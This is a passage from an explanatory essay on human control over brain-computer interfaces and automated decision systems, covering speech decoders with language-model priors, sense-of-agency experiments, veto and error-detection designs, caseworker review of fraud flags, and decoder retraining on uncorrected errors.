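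Asking people how confident they were worked better than using the brain signal. In the dark sessions, weighting votes by stated confidence gave teams of 16 the right answer in 99.4 per cent of the close votes. Baker and colleagues answer that the brain signal is available before a person responds. But their simulated teams still needed everyone's vote, so using the signal saves only the time it takes to ask one more question.

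Even when such a team performs well, it is hard to reconcile with the view that a person must decide. Members choose their own votes, but the software sets how much each vote counts, and a member whose vote it discounts may never find out. To satisfy this view, someone would have to review the result alongside the unweighted votes. Under the tool view, the first question is whose tool the system is. The members do not use it to do anything, so it is most naturally the tool of the commander who acts on the result. That commander would be reckless to rely on it without asking under what conditions it fails.

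On the shared-control view, the model has almost no influence when the vote is lopsided but can decide the outcome when it is close, which is when people are most likely to disagree for good reasons. Better weights could make the team respond more accurately to whether a vehicle is a target, but the team would still not respond to why somebody voted no, as the tracking condition requires. If one member has noticed a red cross on the roof, and her brain activity resembles that of someone who is guessing, the software will give her vote less weight. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand that a method that helps in the dark can do great harm in daylight, and to answer for leaving it on.

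## Can the person tell what the model contributed?

The user of a speech decoder sees a finished sentence, not the separate contributions of the brain signal and the language model. The woman whose "I can't lie flat" appeared on the screen as "I can lie flat" could be aware of three things. She may *notice the error*, seeing that this is not the sentence she attempted. She may know its *source*, which is that the language model's prior outweighed her signal, not that she misspoke. And she may know the system's *tendencies*, such as often dropping negatives.

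People can have any of these without the others. The woman can notice the wrong word and blame herself for attempting it badly. She can know that the decoder tends to drop negatives and still not notice that it has dropped this one, because she is looking at the nurse. A caseworker may know that three in four flags are wrong, yet be unable to tell whether she suspects a particular claimant because of the file or because she read the words "high risk" first.

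### What each view needs the person to know

A person who must decide or be able to stop the machine most needs to notice errors before the output takes effect. Knowing the system's tendencies helps her decide where to look, and Kwik's conditions for weapons include this knowledge. She can stop a wrong sentence without knowing what caused the error.

Tracking requires no awareness from the user at all, and the person who must understand the system's tendencies for tracing may be an engineer.

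On the tool view, the person's knowledge of the model's tendencies matters most, and the source of a particular error matters less, because knowing the tendencies determines which risks she knowingly took. She is also to blame if she notices a mistake and carelessly lets it stand.

Knowing which words came from the model matters most on the shared-control view, because Maslen and Rainey's test of ownership requires the user to reflect on the device's influence. She cannot do that if she mistakes the model's words for her own.

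### When the screen moves by itself

Psychologists call the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes an immediate feeling of having acted from an explicit judgement about who caused an event. Researchers usually study the judgement by asking people about it.

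Lynn, Berger, Riddle and Morsella (2010) told participants to move a line on a screen through a brain-computer interface, but the interface was fake and a computer program moved the line. Participants reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it moved rarely. They seem to have inferred their intentions partly from what they saw. Frequent movement may also have encouraged them to try more often, in which case some of the extra intentions were real. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a machine's output can change people's reports of their intentions than that any particular report was false.

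In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues tested fifteen healthy people with a working interface. Participants imagined clasping their left or right hand, and an EEG decoder moved a cursor to that side. The researchers sometimes delayed the cursor, reversed its direction or moved it at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of it.

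| How the cursor moved | Trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| As decoded, at once | 84% |
| As decoded, 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| In the opposite direction | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| At random, whatever the brain activity | 39% |

People differed widely in how often they claimed control of the random cursor. They were more likely to claim control when the cursor happened to spend more of the time moving the way they were trying to move it. When it moved the right way 65 per cent of the time, they claimed control in about half of the trials. In the trials with a real or reversed cursor, Evans and colleagues found that the decoder's accuracy explained 0.07 per cent of the variation that the cursor's direction did not explain.

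The reversed cursor comes closest to what a language model does. Sometimes a participant's brain activity pointed the wrong way, and the reversal sent the cursor where they wanted it to go. They then tended to feel in control, although the computer had corrected them. Similarly, when a language model's prior compensates for a weak signal and the right word appears, a user may well feel that she produced it unaided. She is right that it is the word she wanted, but she can't tell from that feeling whether it came from her signal or the model.

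Part of this result may come from the wording of the question, since "I was controlling the cursor" can mean that I moved it or merely that it went where I wanted. Evans and colleagues also tested beginners, who had little reason to trust their own imagined movements over what they saw.

### An experienced user with feeling in his arm

In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (2022), Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues studied the paralysed man from Noel and colleagues' clock experiment, who had used his implant for two years. When he attempted one of four hand movements, the system stimulated his muscles to produce it. His real hand was hidden, and he saw a virtual hand on a monitor in its place. The researchers could make either hand do the opposite of what the decoder had detected. He then said whether he had been in control.

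| Real hand | Virtual hand | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| As decoded | As decoded | 100% |
| As decoded | Opposite | 69% |
| Opposite | As decoded | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

When his real hand and the virtual hand moved the same way, the participant was excellent at judging whether he had caused the movement. When they moved differently, the sensations from his arm influenced his judgment more than what he saw. But he still claimed the movement in about half of the trials in which the virtual hand did what he had attempted and his real hand did the opposite. Vision dominated for people who sat still and felt nothing move, but these results show that it does not always do so. Limerick and colleagues describe a theory that would explain the difference, in which people weigh each clue to who caused an event by how reliable it is.

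A speech implant gives its user less information about what the decoder contributed. She may feel her mouth move as she attempts a word, but she learns what the decoder chose only from the screen and the synthetic voice. Her position is therefore closer to that of the people watching the cursor.

The man's answers also depended on his brain activity before the movement. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the 210 trials in which the two hands did not match. A rhythm of about eight cycles a second in his motor cortex helped predict whether he would claim the movement. The prediction depended on the point the wave had reached about a quarter of a second before his hand moved. Using EEG, they found a related effect in healthy people. Two identical outputs can therefore leave a user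 with different impressions of who produced them.

Researchers have looked for a measure that does not rely on people's judgement. One uses perceived timing, because people tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together than they really are. Bertoni and colleagues report that the man in the clock experiment placed all his hand movements too early, and that his error was about 114 milliseconds larger for movements he had triggered himself than for those the researchers had triggered at random. This difference is informative over many trials, but the middle half of his estimates for the movements he triggered covered 299 milliseconds, so the method could not show who had caused a particular movement.

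### Missed help and imagined influence

Assistance is easiest to miss when it arrives just as the person would have acted. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) describes a robotic system that tightened a prosthetic grip when an object began to slip. The help generally lowered people's sense of agency, but less so when it came after 400 or 500 milliseconds, about when they would have reacted themselves. At those delays, a few people did not notice the help and reported high agency. Designers who want users to feel in control therefore have a reason to time help so that its source is harder to detect.

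People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own thoughts to an outside influence. In *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations* (2025), researchers asked people to imagine things while an electrical device or another person's touch supposedly influenced them. Participants could not tell better than chance when anyone was trying to influence them, and the attempts had no direct effect. Healthy participants still felt outside influence on what they imagined, and what the researchers told them affected their estimates of that influence more than the equipment did. A user who is told that a language model "helps" with her sentences might likewise credit the model with words that were entirely her own.

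Participants in the cursor experiment made a subtler version of this mistake. When the cursor followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late, they denied control in 42 per cent of trials, although their brain activity was moving it. The reversed cursor also depended on their brain activity, but they had good reason to deny controlling it because it did not do what they intended.

In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that people feel more agency when a machine's behaviour matches their intentions, even if they have less direct influence over it, and that this supports the tracking condition. In one experiment Tiebosch cites, assistance that improved performance made people feel more in control, even though it took away some of their operational control.

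The parallel is only partial, because tracking also concerns what would have happened if the person had intended something else. The random cursor fails that test, since it would have taken the same path whatever the participant imagined, yet people claimed control whenever it happened to go their way. Feeling in control is therefore better evidence that a person welcomed the outcome than that the system would have followed a different intention. When a manufacturer advertises how much control its users feel, this mostly shows that they usually get what they want.

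### Drivers who felt more control when they reacted late

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared how much control drivers felt they had with how they behaved in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour. They shared the steering with an automated system in one of two ways. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the system turned the wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the system steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

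In every automated trial, the system steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The drivers knew that such failures could happen. After each of eight trials, they rated from 1 to 10 how much in control they had felt, how well the car had understood them and how responsible they had felt.

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, but the data confirmed only one. Drivers felt less understood when they and the system pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The car followed a path recorded in advance and had no understanding of the drivers, so they were responding to how smoothly that path fitted what they wanted to do.

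Drivers who took longer to react to the failure reported *more* control, another statistically significant link, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. They also considered complacency, but that alone would not explain why shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings than traded control. Felt control had no detectable relation to how close a driver came to hitting the motorcyclist.

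The surprising result should be replicated before anyone builds on it. Its p-value was 0.014, but if none of the 15 links existed and the tests were independent, at least one would look this strong by chance in about one study in five (1 − 0.986^15 ≈ 0.19). The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from a single university community, and only one question measured each feeling. The general failure of the predictions is more informative, although a small study can miss real links. George and colleagues warn that people may report feeling in control when they can do little to affect the outcome.

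### Opinions that move with the suggestions

A wrong turn of a steering wheel is visible, but a speaker may find it harder to notice when a sentence differs slightly from what they would have said, especially if their intentions were vague. People who write with an AI assistant face a similar problem.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Another 11,091 people judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers pointed out the changes.

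This evidence shows what people do once they know the source, but not whether they would have noticed it on their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Its participants wrote with an assistant that offered opinionated suggestions as they typed. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only what the assistant presented. A writer who checks each suggestion against her own views will miss this bias, because it lies in what the assistant left out. The paper also cites earlier work in which autocomplete changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported later.

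The finding applies best to spellers that propose whole phrases. A user of ChatBCI-Assist also chooses from a list that a model has written, and if she rejects the suggestions, she must spell the message letter by letter. Rejecting a suggestion takes almost no effort for someone typing on a keyboard, so the implant or EEG user probably has more reason to settle for a phrase that is nearly right.

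The comparison is weaker for a decoder of attempted speech. Its user has usually chosen some words before she sees any, so she can check the output against them. *Reactive Writers* also limits its strongest conclusions to opinionated assistants. The prior in the 2023 speech trial favoured common word sequences rather than one side of an argument. Favouring common wording can still change the opinion expressed, as when "I'm not sure I agree" becomes "I'm sure I agree." A large language model that rewrites whole sentences could also introduce the distortions that Röttger and colleagues found.

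They also used their data to train *reward models*, which score possible outputs, to reduce the distortions writers objected to. This reduced the distortions, but users accepted the resulting text less often. A company that tuned a decoder to maximise the share of sentences users accept might therefore make users sound more confident and opinionated than they are, even as its acceptance rate improved.

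### Confidence scores, marked words and practice with errors

Designers could show the user how confident the decoder is, mark the words the model supplied, or train the user on known errors. The experiments above, along with some arithmetic, suggest that some of these remedies would help more than others, although the experiments were not designed to test them.

A *confidence score* helps people notice errors. The invented user's decoder displays "can" in all 900 sentences, although she attempts "can't" in 100 of them. The decoder's confidence is 96 per cent when the signal also favours "can", but 73 per cent when it favours "can't". If the screen highlighted every word with confidence below 80 per cent, it would highlight "can" in 275 sentences, including 75 of the 100 in which she attempted "can't".

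Almost three in four of those highlights would be false alarms, about the same share as among the caseworker's flags. The speaker usually knows what she tried to say, so she can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, whereas the caseworker has to investigate to find out which flags are wrong. But the remedy depends on accurate scores, which the combinations of neural decoder and language model described earlier did not reliably produce.

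*Marking the model's words* would show which words depended on the model. A system could underline a word whenever the signal alone would have produced a different one. In this example, it would underline the same 275 sentences. The two displays would differ if the prior were stronger. If it favoured "can" by 100 to 1, the decoder would display "can" with 97 per cent confidence even when the signal favoured "can't" by 3 to 1, and only the underline would reveal the conflict.

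Marking the words that the language model changed requires a separate reading of the signal, which a single network that produces whole sentences may not offer. In Brain2Qwerty v2, the encoder alone got more than half of the words wrong, so a language model that rewrote most of those words would leave about half the text underlined, and users might soon stop looking. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study kept the AI's text even when they knew about its distortions, so knowing the source may not change what people accept. The study of imagined influence suggests that users might also disown an underlined word they did intend. Each mark should probably show the word that the signal suggested, labeled as such, so that the user can choose between the two.

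*Practice with known errors* would teach a user the decoder's tendencies faster than ordinary use does. By the earlier estimate, a user with an implant as accurate as Harrell's would meet a reversed meaning only about once every two and a half days. In training, a designer could plant several in an hour and reveal each one afterwards. The user would then learn what a lost negative looks like and which phrasings avoid it. She would also need to know the real error rate, or she might start to distrust a decoder that is usually right.

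Experience of errors alone may not be enough. George and colleagues' drivers met a failure in all eight automated trials, yet their sense of control bore little relation to their performance. Planted feedback can also affect the skill it is meant to support. *Mine Works Better* (2021) describes work by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which falsely positive feedback helped people who controlled an interface poorly but worsened the performance of those who had controlled it well. Planted errors might do similar harm if users changed how they attempted a word to fix a mistake they had not made. A trainer could avoid this by planting errors only in recorded sentences, then test whether the practice worked by comparing how many new errors trained and untrained users catch in live speech.

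## Is the power to stop or correct enough?

A speaker who notices that her speech decoder has turned "can't" into "can" still has to correct it before the nurse lowers the bed. To stop or correct a machine, a person needs a reason to suspect an error, enough time to act before the output takes effect, a way to intervene that the system responds to, and the ability to bear the consequences of stopping.

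The benefits office could lack any one of these. If the software suspends payments at midnight and the caseworkers arrive at nine, they have no time to prevent a wrong suspension. If dismissing a flag only passes it to a supervisor who confirms everything, they have no effective way to stop a suspension. If the screen shows only "high risk", they have no reason to doubt a flag. And if a dismissal requires a two-page justification while a confirmation requires one click, stopping a suspension takes too much effort. In each case, the agency could still truthfully say that its caseworkers have the power to override the software.

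### What the common designs cost

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* reports that Casey Harrell communicated at 56 words a minute over two years of using a speech interface at home. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so a typical one took 11 to 12 seconds. He selected on-screen buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second.

If he had to *confirm* each sentence in this way before a voice read it out, each would take 4 to 9 per cent longer, plus the time he needed to check it. Confirming every word would cut his speed to between 29 and 38 words a minute. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, suggest using a separate, highly reliable signal to endorse messages when the stakes are high, which would limit the delay to the sentences that matter most. Confirmation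 protects a user who does nothing, because no sentence is read out without it. But it doesn't protect someone who confirms out of habit, and it can delay a call for help.

With a *delay*, the system waits, then speaks unless the user cancels. A user who looks away, or whose eye tracker has lost her gaze, therefore counts as having agreed to whatever the screen shows. Waiting three seconds after each sentence would also reduce Harrell's speed from 56 to about 44 words a minute. His system already took a median of 1.8 seconds to finalize a sentence with its newer decoder, and 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. He could do little checking during that pause because the language models were still choosing among candidate sentences.

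A *cancel command* takes no time or effort until someone uses it. It works for outputs that last a while, such as a wheelchair's trip across a hall, but not for a one-word answer, which is over before anyone can cancel it.

An *off switch* stops everything, including the user's means of explaining why she stopped it. Sankaran and colleagues point out that users cannot physically switch off the implants that current speech decoders rely on, so they propose using a reliable control signal to turn the decoding or the data stream on and off. Harrell had a "privacy mode" that stopped his data from being recorded, but he depended on his carers to connect and remove the equipment. Stopping a wheelchair may itself be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing.

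*Later correction* takes time only when something has gone wrong, but by then the listener has already heard the sentence. Saying "I meant can't" works if the nurse has not yet touched the bed. Sankaran and colleagues note that when a decoder turns speech attempts into sound almost at once, the user has no time to correct an error beforehand and may have to produce another phrase to repair it.

Harrell, a motivated user, corrected roughly 28 per cent of the sentences that needed it, according to his records, although he had no correction screen in the first months. The decoder got 53.3 per cent of his 183,060 sentences completely right. He corrected another 12.9 per cent, and left uncorrected 26.1 per cent that he rated as mostly correct and about 8 per cent that he rated as incorrect. His corrections were usually small, changing on average 1.3 words in a sentence of about ten.

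He knew what he had tried to say, he wanted people to understand him, and the system applied his corrections. He probably left many mistakes alone because his listeners could work out what he meant, or because it was quicker to say the sentence again. A low rate of correction therefore does not prove that someone was inattentive.

### How late can someone change their mind?

People can also cancel their own movements, but not if they try too late. The *readiness potential*, an electrical change over the motor areas of the brain, can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people can still stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun.

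*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of work with the same BCI system, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point if they pressed the button with a foot while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random times, and the researchers used EEG recordings from this stage to train a classifier to predict presses. In the next two stages, the computer turned the light red when the classifier predicted a press. Sensors on the calf showed when the leg muscles became active.

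People beat the computer in about two-thirds of trials when the red light came at random, but in only about a third when it followed the classifier's predictions. In roughly 20 per cent of trials they pressed the button despite the red light, and in about 15 per cent they started to move but stopped before pressing it. Timing explained much of the difference. People rarely moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop partway.

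In the remaining trials, the light turned red and nobody moved. These trials were ambiguous because participants might have cancelled a movement or might never have been about to make one. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues checked in two ways. In 40 per cent of trials, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement. They also found a separate brain signal of preparation in the ambiguous trials, which was absent when the light had turned red at random. At least some of the people who stayed still had therefore cancelled a movement they were preparing.

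The 200-millisecond limit varies from one movement to the next, and estimates of it differ. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate of about 130 milliseconds by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used a different method. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people could still halt a partly started movement until the change in force on a sensor passed a threshold.

The main lesson for decoders is that an early brain signal does not commit a person to moving. A machine that acted on the readiness potential 700 milliseconds before a movement would take away about half a second in which the person could still have cancelled it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* therefore warns against triggering any critical action this way. This supports Koecke's demand for a veto, except in the last fifth of a second before the movement, when a soldier with an ordinary rifle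 can't cancel it either.

The experiment is less informative about how people reconsider. Its participants stopped because a light turned red, and the 200 milliseconds probably include the time they took to see the light and react. Someone who reconsiders unprompted might face a different limit. Participants could also stop a foot halfway to the button, but a decoded mouse click can't be stopped partway. For a paralysed user, engineers largely determine the point of no return. If the system delays each click by half a second, the user has that much longer to cancel, provided the system can recognise the cancellation.

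### A veto that also has to be decoded

A person who cannot move or speak may have to send the veto through the implant that caused the problem. The decoder can misread the veto too, and is most likely to when the signal is already poor. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a control signal that is easy to tell apart from speech. One option is an attempted hand movement, which researchers have decoded reliably from the same implant as speech. Others are eye gaze, a foot movement or an unintelligible sound, if the user can still make one. Gaze doesn't depend on the implant, but Harrell's eye tracker needed recalibrating when he or the monitor moved or the light changed.

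Another approach uses a second decoder to detect the brain's response when the user notices an error, without waiting for the user to send anything. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work showing that such responses can be detected after a single error and used to correct the machine or to adapt it.

Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017), in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, found a similar signal in the motor areas where surgeons usually place implants for movement. Two monkeys used a BCI to move a cursor and select the highlighted square in a keyboard-like grid. A classifier could tell wrong selections from right ones using the monkeys' brain activity, with 96 per cent accuracy shortly after a selection and 84 per cent before it was complete.

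They used these predictions in two ways. In the *undo* mode, the system waited 400 milliseconds after each selection and deleted it if the classifier detected an error. With this mode, the two monkeys conveyed information 20 and 32 per cent faster. In the *prevent* mode, whenever the classifier predicted an error, the system lengthened the time the cursor had to stay on a square by 50 milliseconds, which gave the monkey a chance to move the cursor away. The gains were 24 and 23 per cent. A false alarm is much less disruptive in this mode, because the monkey only has to wait a moment longer instead of making the selection again.

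The researchers had made the task hard, so that the monkeys selected the right square about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated that the undo mode could more than double performance at a success rate of 65 per cent but reduce it at 95 per cent. To see why, suppose the main decoder gets 50 of a user's 1,000 commands wrong. A veto decoder catches 90 per cent of the wrong commands and mistakenly cancels 5 per cent of the right ones, so it stops 45 errors and about 48 correct commands. The error rate among the commands carried out falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, but more than half of the cancellations are mistakes.

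| Wrong commands in 1,000 | Errors stopped | Right commands cancelled | Errors among executed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 0.1% |

With 50 wrong commands, the veto decoder is worth having if carrying out a wrong command is at least slightly worse than cancelling a right one. With only 10, carrying out a wrong command has to be more than five times as bad. That is easily true of a wheelchair near the edge of a platform, but probably not of a typed letter. The averages also don't show which commands the decoder cancels. If it cancels one correct "stop" in twenty, it could cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so designers should exempt "stop" from the veto.

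The calculation also assumes that the user notices every error, since an unnoticed one is unlikely to produce the signal. She might miss a fluent sentence that differs from hers by one small word. If she notices only 60 per cent of the wrong commands and the veto decoder catches 90 per cent of those, it stops 27 errors instead of 45, and about 2.5 per cent of the executed commands are still wrong.

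### Who exercised the veto?

In later work with people, the system acted without asking them. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues tested three men with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor through implants (*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, 2026, preprint). They trained a classifier to recognise brain activity from periods when the cursor was moving away from its target, and from the 200 milliseconds before each one. When the classifier detected an error, the system cut the cursor's speed to 30 per cent of what the main decoder had computed. The researchers chose to slow the cursor rather than stop it so that the men could still see what it was doing and correct it.

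The share of successful trials rose for two of the men. The third already reached nearly every target, so he had little room to improve on that measure. All three found the task easier with the slowing on. For one man, the classifier also helped, without retraining, in a harder task that involved grabbing and dragging objects. But the comparison was not randomised. Each session began without the slowing, because the researchers needed data to train the classifier, and the two conditions then alternated. Practice within a session may therefore explain part of the improvement.

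The researchers did not explicitly tell the men that they were testing this feature, though the men could notice that the cursor moved differently. One of them said, "I felt I had better control of the cursor." The cursor's path gave him reason to say so, but he had not decided to slow it down. The error detector is a passive BCI, so it needed no command from him.

In Even-Chen and colleagues' prevent mode, the system only gives the monkey more time, and the monkey moves the cursor away or keeps it there. In their undo mode, the system itself deletes the selection. The veto in the example of 1,000 commands resembles the undo mode in that the person's brain activity is the evidence, and the system decides whether it is strong enough to cancel the command.

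Automatic correction triggered by a brain's surprise response could be compared to a reflex. Someone who pulls a hand away from a hot pan hasn't decided to do so, but we still regard the movement as their own. The comparison works reasonably well for correcting a cursor that drifts off course. It works less well for speech, because a person may see a wrong word and prefer it to the one she attempted. If the system deletes that word because her brain registered surprise, it overrides her decision to keep it.

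The opposite failure matters more to people who value a veto as a chance to think again. Suppose she correctly commands her wheelchair to enter a room, then remembers that her brother is asleep there. The decoder has made no mistake, so there may be no error signal to detect. Because an automatic veto catches only differences between her command and the machine's action, she still needs a cancel command of her own for when she changes her mind.

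Even-Chen and colleagues suggest that a future system could go further and select the intended key by itself. In their experiments, they could identify which of four directions the intended square lay in for 68 per cent of one monkey's errors and 76 per cent of the other's. At those rates, a quarter to a third of the system's corrections would start in the wrong direction. A system could instead pause and offer the alternative, which would be slower but would leave the choice to the user. She could also be told how the detector works, set its sensitivity and turn it off. Even-Chen and colleagues expect that a person who knew about the detector might learn to produce a clearer error signal, and the signal would then begin to resemble a deliberate command.

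### Do people correct a classifier's mistakes?

Unlike a speaker, a caseworker doesn't know the right answer in advance. If she believes the software's scores, automation bias may lead her to accept a wrong flag or to not look for fraud where the software has flagged nothing. The power to dismiss flags helps only with the first error. It doesn't help her find the 40 fraudulent claims that the office's classifier misses.

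People who study oversight often measure how frequently reviewers override a system, but that rate alone can mislead. The table compares three invented caseworkers who each handle the office's 650 flags, 160 of them right and 490 wrong.

| Caseworker | Wrong flags dismissed | Right flags dismissed | Remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 0 of 490 | 0 of 160 | 25% |
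| Dismisses one in five without reading the file | 98 of 490 | 32 of 160 | 25% |
| Reads each file carefully | 392 of 490 | 16 of 160 | 60% |

The second caseworker overrides the software 20 per cent of the time and looks more independent than the first. But the flags she upholds are no more accurate, because she dismisses right and wrong ones equally often. She spares some honest claimants by chance and lets some fraud through. The careful caseworker dismisses 63 per cent of all flags, so a manager who trusted the software might think she was not doing her job.

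An override rate becomes informative once someone knows how often the system is wrong. If the office's caseworkers dismiss only 5 per cent of flags, or about 33, at least 457 of the 490 wrong flags will stand, even if every dismissal is correct. The German court found that a low SCHUFA score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. This shows how much the score mattered, but not whether bank staff failed to correct its errors. To establish that, the court would have needed to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

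### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. In the benefits office, for example, officials might learn that three in four flags are wrong and respond that a caseworker reviews every flag, without asking whether they should use such a classifier at all. The review would satisfy the oversight rule and the classifier would stay. When an honest claimant lost her rent money, the caseworker who clicked "confirm" would get the blame.

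Companies have an incentive to make a similar argument, as SCHUFA did when it pointed to the lender's role. The Court of Justice rejected that argument but did not examine how well bank employees could spot a bad score. A regulator can require a reviewer to have authority and competence without knowing how many errors that reviewer catches.

Defenders of oversight can reply that reviewers get poor results because they work under poor conditions. A caseworker who has two minutes for each flag, no information about error rates and a manager who questions every flag she dismisses would miss most mistakes even if she were excellent at her job. On this view, her failures are a reason to give her more time and better information, not to give up on human review.

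An agency could test this reply by mixing closed cases with known outcomes into the queue, varying the time and information that caseworkers get, and counting how many wrong flags and how many right flags they dismiss. If they catch 80 per cent of wrong flags with twenty minutes each but only 20 per cent with two, the conditions were at fault. If they do no better with twenty minutes than with two, the file probably doesn't contain the facts they need, and longer review will not help.

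Even if the reply is right, longer reviews require much more staff time. Spending two minutes on each of 650 flags takes about 22 hours, while spending twenty minutes on each takes about 217. An agency that bought the classifier to save staff time may refuse to pay for the extra hours. If so, it cannot defend the system by describing what caseworkers would do with twenty minutes per flag. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would leave 218 flags, which caseworkers could review for twenty minutes each in about 73 hours, but the system would miss 40 more fraudulent claims.

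Managers decide the classifier's threshold and which facts it uses. A caseworker can dismiss a flag and restore one claimant's payments, but she cannot change the threshold or add hospital stays to those facts, so the classifier will make the same mistake with other claimants.

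## Who is in control when person and decoder both learn?

When the caseworker dismisses a wrong flag, the classifier doesn't change. But many decoders learn from their users' corrections, so correcting a mistake in one sentence, or leaving it uncorrected, can change how the decoder handles the next hundred. The user also learns by seeing which attempts work. After a year, it can be hard to tell whether the person or the software caused a wrong word.

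### Why decoders need updating

The signals a decoder receives *drift*, meaning that the same attempt produces a different recording from one day to the next. Electrodes shift slightly and pick up different neurons, and brain activity varies, for example with tiredness. Suppose an electrode records 20 pulses when a man tries to click a mouse and 10 when he rests, and the decoder clicks whenever the count is above 15. If the electrode moves and every count falls by 6, his attempts produce only 14 pulses and the mouse stops clicking, even though he is doing the same thing he did the day before.

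Engineers can fix this by recalibrating with *known targets*. The system tells the man when to click and when to rest, records averages of 14 and 4, and moves the threshold to 9. The labels come from the instructions, so a bad decoder cannot corrupt them. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes how Casey Harrell calibrated his cursor this way each day. As targets appeared, the software treated his brain signals as attempts to move the cursor straight towards each one and hold it still on arrival. He spent about 17 minutes a day on this with his first cursor decoder and about 9 with a later one.

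Some decoders need less frequent attention. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a man with ALS who operated computer applications with six spoken commands, using electrodes on the surface of the brain. Nobody retrained or recalibrated the decoder for three months, and its median accuracy was 90.59 per cent, or roughly one error in every ten commands. But six commands are much easier to tell apart than 125,000 words.

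Training the decoder on known targets interrupts whatever the user is doing. The alternative is to let the user speak freely and use the decoder's own output, after any corrections, as the label for the brain activity that produced it. This takes almost no extra time, but the label then depends on what the decoder wrote and whether the user corrected it.

### How an uncorrected error becomes training data

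The invented speaker who attempts "can" 800 times and "can't" 100 times shows what can go wrong. Her signal favours the right word by 3 to 1 in three out of four attempts, but the prior favours "can" by 8 to 1, so the decoder always displays "can". She corrects 20 of the 100 mistakes and leaves the other 80, perhaps because the nurse understood her anyway. Overnight, the system retrains both its prior and its model of her signal on these sentences.

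If the system counts every uncorrected sentence as right, it learns from 880 examples of "can" and 20 of "can't", and the prior for "can" rises to 44 to 1. Its model of the signal gets worse too, because 80 of the recordings labelled "can" come from attempts at "can't". A recording that used to favour "can't" by 3 to 1 now favours it by only about 2.5 to 1.

An engineer might therefore use only the sentences she has confirmed or corrected. This keeps out the false labels but leaves 800 examples of "can" and 20 of "can't", so the prior is still 40 to 1. If the decoder can combine repeated attempts, and the signal favours "can't" each time, the table shows how many attempts she needs before the word appears.

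| What the decoder has learned from | "can" | "can't" | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she really attempted | 800 | 100 | 2 |
| Confirmed and corrected sentences only | 800 | 20 | 4 |
| Every sentence, with uncorrected ones counted as right | 880 | 20 | 5 |

A check on held-out sentences may miss the problem if those sentences carry the same false labels. A decoder that always writes "can" would then appear to be right in 880 cases out of 900, or 98 per cent, when the true figure is 89 per cent. Even if she corrected all 100 mistakes, the prior would return to 8 to 1 and a single attempt would still fail.

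### Two years of updates at home

Harrell's system learned partly from sentences he had confirmed. He used it on 444 of 653 days. Once his care partners could start it without a researcher, he used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day. He produced 1.96 million words, eight or nine times as fast as he had communicated with a head-controlled mouse or through an expert interpreter.

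The latest decoder's word accuracy of 99.2 per cent comes from copying sessions. In daily life Harrell rated the sentences himself and judged 92 per cent at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected. The two figures are not comparable because the first counts words and the second counts sentences. Harrell also set the threshold for "mostly correct" at about two-thirds of the words. One sentence he put in that category was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", and a reader cannot tell which of its words are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check his ratings independently, and that accuracy was not consistently as high in conversation as in copying.

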